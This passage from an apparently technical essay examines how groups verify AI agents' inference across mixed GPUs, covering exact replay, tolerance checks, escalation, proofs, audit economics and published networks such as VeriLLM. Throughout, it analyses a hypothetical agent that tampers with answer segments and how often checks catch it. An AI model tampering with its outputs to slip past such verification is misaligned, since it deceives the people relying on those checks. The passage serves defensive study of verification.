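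A proof doesn't depend on who owns the machine. This matters most between the rival states discussed earlier, because neither would accept the other's root key, but each could check a proof on its own processors. The monitored data centre would have to serve a version of the model that the proof system supports. The proofs would cover only the answers the data centre submitted, so they couldn't reveal a second, unapproved model running on other machines in the same building.

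## How could a mixed group of agents combine these checks?

In a group with different GPUs, every member can run a loose check, and the group can save exact replays, emulation and proofs for answers that fail it. The earlier example of ten verifiers shows how much this can help.

### Ten verifiers, four matching GPUs

Suppose agent B answers on an H100. Four of the ten verifiers have H100s, three have A100s, two have L40S GPUs and one has an RTX 4090. As before, B tampers with two of 20 segments, each 40 tokens long, and every verifier checks two at random. Ten matching machines would catch B 88.5% of the time. If exact matching leaves only the four H100s, the chance falls to:

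1 − (153/190)⁴ ≈ 58%

The other six agents have to stay out of this check because their GPUs differ from B's. At a token match rate of 98%, segments generated honestly on two different GPUs match completely only about 20% of the time, so all six would approve fewer than one in 10,000 honest answers. Under the rule of Chong and colleagues, a mismatch from any one of them could start the rejection of B's work.

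The four H100 owners could make up the loss by checking five segments each, which raises detection to about 91%. This takes the same total computation as ten verifiers checking two segments each, but each owner does two and a half times as much work, and B has fewer people to bribe.

The remedies from earlier sections change the result as follows:

| Check | Verifiers that count | Chance of catching B | Main drawback |
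|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 4 | 58% | Six verifiers are idle |
| Neutral pool of reference machines | 10 | 88.5% | Everyone depends on the pool's operator |
| Reproducible kernels | 10 | 88.5% | B has to use them for every answer |
| Emulation of the H100 | 10 | 88.5% | Very slow for six verifiers |
| Tolerance that catches 90% of tampered segments | 10 | 85.5% | False alarms |
| Proof covering every token | Any 1 | Almost 100% | Tens of times the GPU time for B |

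The group could also match verifiers to each provider's machine, so that A100 owners check A100 providers, for example. Every verifier would have work, but the detection rate would depend on the provider's GPU. It would be 58% for an H100, 48% for an A100, 35% for an L40S and 19% for an RTX 4090, so a provider who planned to cheat would buy the GPU that is rarest in the group.

A neutral pool would contain a machine of every approved type and be run by someone with no stake in the answers. But if all ten verifiers send their segments to the same pool, choosing the verifiers at random achieves little, because the pool could regenerate the whole answer with the same total computation.

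For reproducible kernels, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* proposes ReproFuse, which does all its arithmetic with fused multiply-adds that follow IEEE 754. The kernels that do most of the model's computation therefore give the same bits on different GPU architectures, so verifiers could compare results on their own GPUs without a slow emulator.

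Even if the tolerance check caught only half of the tampered segments, ten verifiers using it would detect B about 65% of the time, which is still more often than four verifiers that require exact matches. This assumes that the tampering is noticeable, and a single altered digit may not be.

### False alarms add up

The table's tolerance check also rejects some honest work. If it wrongly rejects 1% of honest segments, and ten verifiers make 20 checks between them, at least one check will fail for about 18% of honest answers.

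Longer tasks are worse. If a group of agents completes a task in 100 steps and checks each step once, with the same 1% rate and independent errors, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the chance of a false rejection below 1% per task, each check could wrongly reject only about one honest step in 10,000. These errors may not be independent, because most of them could affect the provider with the noisiest GPU.

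If the group rejects every answer that fails a check, it has to loosen its tolerance until false alarms are very rare, which lets more cheating through. It can avoid much of this by escalating failed checks. When an A100 owner flags a segment, an H100 owner replays just that segment exactly, and the group punishes B only if the replay fails too. An honest answer needs 0.2 replays on average. If H100s reproduce each other's results as well as they did in the EigenAI tests, escalation removes almost all of the false alarms, while detection stays at 85.5%.

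The group can then use a stricter first check, because a false alarm leads only to a short replay. Suppose a tighter limit catches 99% of tampered segments but flags 5% of honest ones. Detection rises to about 88%. Most honest answers now have at least one flagged segment, but each answer needs only one 40-token replay on average.

The second check has to avoid the rounding difference that caused the false alarm, which another A100 owner would probably reproduce. If no verifier has B's GPU, the group could emulate it, even if that takes hours, because few segments would need it. TAO, by Yao and colleagues, has a similar structure. It requires the provider to commit to its device type, kernel versions and number formats along with its answer. The group could also use this information to identify which verifiers can do the exact replay.

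Escalation delays the final decision, so A should hold a large refund until the replay finishes. It also lets a malicious verifier waste other people's time by flagging everything. The group could charge verifiers for wrong flags, but the charge has to be small, or A100 owners will stop reporting real differences.

### VeriLLM

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published test of a mixed network, a prototype with six Nvidia RTX 5090s, two A100s and two Apple M4 machines. The network divides a model into groups of layers, and a scheduler randomly picks one machine to compute each group and several to verify the result.

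The verifiers recompute their layers in one fast pass over the finished text. Each publishes a commitment to its internal values before anyone knows which values the network will inspect, so a verifier that skipped the computation can't copy the right values from another verifier. A program on a blockchain then compares the sampled values within a tolerance, and a majority of verifiers decides whether to accept the answer.

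Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B on an M4 and an RTX 5090. In a sample of 1,024 internal values, 30 had different exponents on the two machines. When the RTX 5090 ran a 4-bit version of the model, 170 had different exponents. The chosen limit of 5%, or about 51 values, separates the two cases. The count of 30 is a little puzzling, though, because a larger sample of 3,584 values, also taken without the 4-bit version, had only one different exponent.

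Across all the tests, the chosen limits caught 99.85% of cheating and rejected 1.9% of honest work. A stricter limit on exponents caught 99.97% of cheating but rejected 5.2% of honest work. The honest runs included matching machines and different platforms, all in 32-bit arithmetic, and the paper doesn't give a separate false alarm rate for Apple machines checking Nvidia ones. That rate could be well above 1.9% if most false alarms came from the mixed pairs.

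A rejected provider can ask once for a larger committee. In the example payments, a provider that accepts its rejection loses 2 units. If it appeals, it ends up with a gain of 6 if it wins and a loss of 10 if it doesn't. With a probability q of winning, appealing is better when:

6q − 10(1 − q) > −2

This is true when q is greater than one half. So as long as most verifiers in the whole network are honest, an honest provider should appeal and a cheat should not. The second committee may have to be large. If 70% of verifiers are honest and numerical errors are negligible, it needs 58 members to reach the right decision at least 99% of the time, according to the paper's formula.

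The appeal protects B from a committee that happened to contain too many dishonest verifiers, but not from being rejected for unusual hardware. If B has a Mac and its rounding falls outside the limit, a larger committee of Nvidia GPUs will measure the same difference and reject B again. The paper describes each group of machines as homogeneous, but the scheduler's selection formula includes only which model and layers a machine holds. To make appeals fair, the network would also have to take hardware into account.

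### Prime Intellect and newer networks

Prime Intellect, which organises AI projects on other people's computers, has run the largest of these networks. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), it used TOPLOC to check a random sample of the text that outside machines generated to train a model. The machines' owners didn't know which outputs the validators would check, so they had reason to generate every output honestly.

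Prime Intellect's next large run produced four million reasoning examples on 1,253 GPUs, ranging from consumer RTX 3090s to H200s, according to its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). For large models, several machines each ran a different set of layers. If the final result passed, the network accepted the whole group's work. If it failed, the network replayed the layers stage by stage to find the first faulty machine and penalised only that one. Checking typically took 25 times less compute than repeating the inference.

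The network issued 37 penalties, all of which Prime Intellect counts as false alarms, a rate of 0.000925%. At that rate, the chance of any false alarm in 100 checks would be less than 0.1%. But the company doesn't explain how it knew that the penalised machines were honest. It also doesn't report how much cheating the checks would have caught, which matters because a very loose check would also have few false alarms.

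Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), invited owners of AMD's MI300X to join and described the new version of TOPLOC as robust across GPU types. It gives no results for AMD and Nvidia machines checking each other's outputs. A later account of which GPUs took part lists only Nvidia models.

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, calculate how low the false alarm rate has to be. In their proposed market, owners of spare GPUs run models for strangers, and the market holds their pay for a week. An owner caught cheating loses all the held pay, which serves as a deposit.

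Suppose a job pays r, and cheating on it gains at most that much. Let E be the pay currently held, p the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit catches cheating, and f the chance that it wrongly condemns honest work. Cheating doesn't pay if:

p × d × E ≥ r

An honest worker loses p × f × E per job on average. If workers will tolerate losing a share s of their income this way, the market also needs:

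p × f × E ≤ s × r

Both conditions can hold only if f/d is no greater than s. If s is 1% and audits catch 90% of cheating, the false alarm rate can't exceed 0.9%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, no audit rate satisfies both conditions. Auditing more often makes cheating less attractive but drives honest workers away. Holding the pay for longer doesn't help, because it raises both kinds of loss equally.

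VeriLLM's published rates would fail this test, since 1.9% divided by 99.85% is about 1.9%. They could pass with escalation, because what matters is how often honest workers finally lose money. An exact replay that cleared half of the false alarms would be just enough. Lin and Zhang's design allows for escalation. Each model has an audit contract that lists the eligible types of hardware, the method of comparison and the steps for an appeal, and an auditor can abstain when it can't explain a difference.

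If the false alarm rate is low enough, the market needs few audits. Lin and Zhang calculate that auditing each worker about once every three days is enough, assuming a week's pay is held, a 90% detection rate and a safety factor of two. This rate is the same whether the worker completes 200 jobs a day or 20,000, because a busier worker has more pay to lose and each job can therefore have a lower chance of being audited.

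They also tested BeeNet, a working network with a similar design. They sent sixteen greedy requests to two models, and each model returned the same text every time, but all the requests went to machines labelled as RTX 4090s. The test therefore doesn't show what happens on mixed hardware, which they list as an open problem.

Other networks mostly avoid comparing numbers. According to *HadAgent* (2026), validators in the Bittensor network score the answers, and validators with larger deposits have more influence. This method tolerates rounding differences, but a cheaper model can score well if its answers are good enough. Ritual relies on protected hardware or cryptographic proofs. TensorOpera serves models on mixed GPUs, but a central operator assigns the work.

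No published experiment appears to have verified the work of a multi-agent system across chips from different vendors. VeriLLM compared Apple and Nvidia hardware, but only for a single model's inference. Its ten machines were not agents that planned, called tools and passed work to one another.

### Closed models

Re-execution needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a closed model, even if their machines would reproduce its numbers exactly. If agent A runs on Claude and agent B on GPT-5, neither can rerun the other's model, and the ten verifiers can't rerun either one. B's supplier would have to provide attestation or a proof that hides the weights, because a customer can't add these from outside.

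*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) suggests making this gap explicit by giving each agent a certificate that states whether others can reproduce its work. If the agent doesn't commit to reproducibility, a replay check returns "inconclusive" and the agent drops one level of trust. A could still hire it to draft a letter but require another check before it sends money. An agent that promises full reproducibility has to match exactly, which different GPUs can prevent.

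The group also needs to know that B's recorded input is genuine, since B could otherwise replace the prompt with one that fits its answer. Under the same proposal, whoever sends B a message signs a commitment to it, so B can't change the message later without invalidating the signature. This works between agents, but an ordinary web page isn't signed this way, so B's saved copy shows only what B claims to have read.

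### Tools and web pages that change

Replaying a whole task requires a record of what B's tools returned and of any web pages B read, as they were at the time.

*Repair or Resample* (2026) describes a way to use such records to find the causes of failures in multi-agent systems. The investigator restarts the system with the original task, starting state and settings. Whenever an agent calls a model or a tool, the replay software compares the call with the recorded one and returns the recorded reply if they match, or stops if they don't. At the step under investigation, the investigator makes a change and lets the system continue with live models and tools.

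The recorded part is reliable only if the agents' own software behaves the same way each time and someone resets, isolates or restores everything outside that software. For example, replaying a refund against the real payment system could pay the customer twice.

On mixed hardware, the record should include the model's replies as well as the tools' replies. Otherwise, a near-tie between two tokens could resolve differently on the verifier's machine, changing the next tool call and stopping the replay. With the model's replies recorded, verifiers can check each one separately using teacher forcing.

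### Correct steps, wrong result

Suppose agent B reads an order worth 120 Danish kroner and passes only the number to agent C, which assumes dollars and refunds $120 for an order worth less than $20. Both agents ran the agreed models on the inputs they received, so all ten verifiers would approve both steps. Two agents could also each confirm that a customer has had no refund, and then both send one.

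Checking the messages between agents would catch some of these mistakes. Agent A could require a currency with every amount, and the payment system could refuse a second refund for the same order. Ordinary software can enforce such rules on any machine without rerunning a model.

The group should also finish its checks before any step that is hard to reverse, though small, reversible steps can continue in the meantime. *TensorCommitments* (2026) points out that a wrong answer inside an agent can become a tool call or a database entry that later steps rely on. If C pays the refund while the verifiers are still checking B's answer, finding the error won't bring the money back.

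### Agreeing on decisions

The group could also compare B's actions instead of its tokens or bits. All ten verifiers can then take part, but they have to decide what counts as the same action.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels of comparison for agents that use tools. A verifier can compare the final decision, the set of tools used, the order of the tool calls, or their order and exact arguments. Two runs may both approve a refund although only one looked up the purchase. Another pair may use the same tools in the same order but reach opposite decisions. A verifier should therefore compare both the decision and the tool calls that led to it.

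Some differences in the arguments, such as the order of the fields in a request, don't matter, but a different account number almost always does. The group can catch B's planted digit by comparing the account number with the customer's record, which works better than any numerical tolerance and requires no GPU.

*Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a test of this kind for NATO and for AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. In its hypothetical example, two allied unmanned systems have the same model and the same information. Each has to wait for a local check before recommending that it share a sensor track. One computer is busy, so its check misses a deadline and its software follows a different rule. The article reports no such failure in any actual exercise.

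The proposed test would replay the same mission on the different computers that allies use. Testers would vary the batch load, power limits, processor speed and tool delays, first one at a time and then together. The test would allow systems to choose different words or rank two acceptable routes differently. But a system must never gain a permission because a check timed out, and a missing check should always lead to a more restricted response.

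The refund agents could adopt the same rule. If the verifiers disagree about a refund, or too few of them can run a suitable check, the group holds the payment until a person reviews it. Rounding differences between honest agents would then cause delays instead of wrong payments or lost deposits. A dishonest agent could still cause delays on purpose, so the group would need to track which agents repeatedly cause them.

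Ten verifiers can agree on a wrong decision. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Ten verifiers that all use the same model have much more in common than those 27 programs did, even if each runs on a different GPU.
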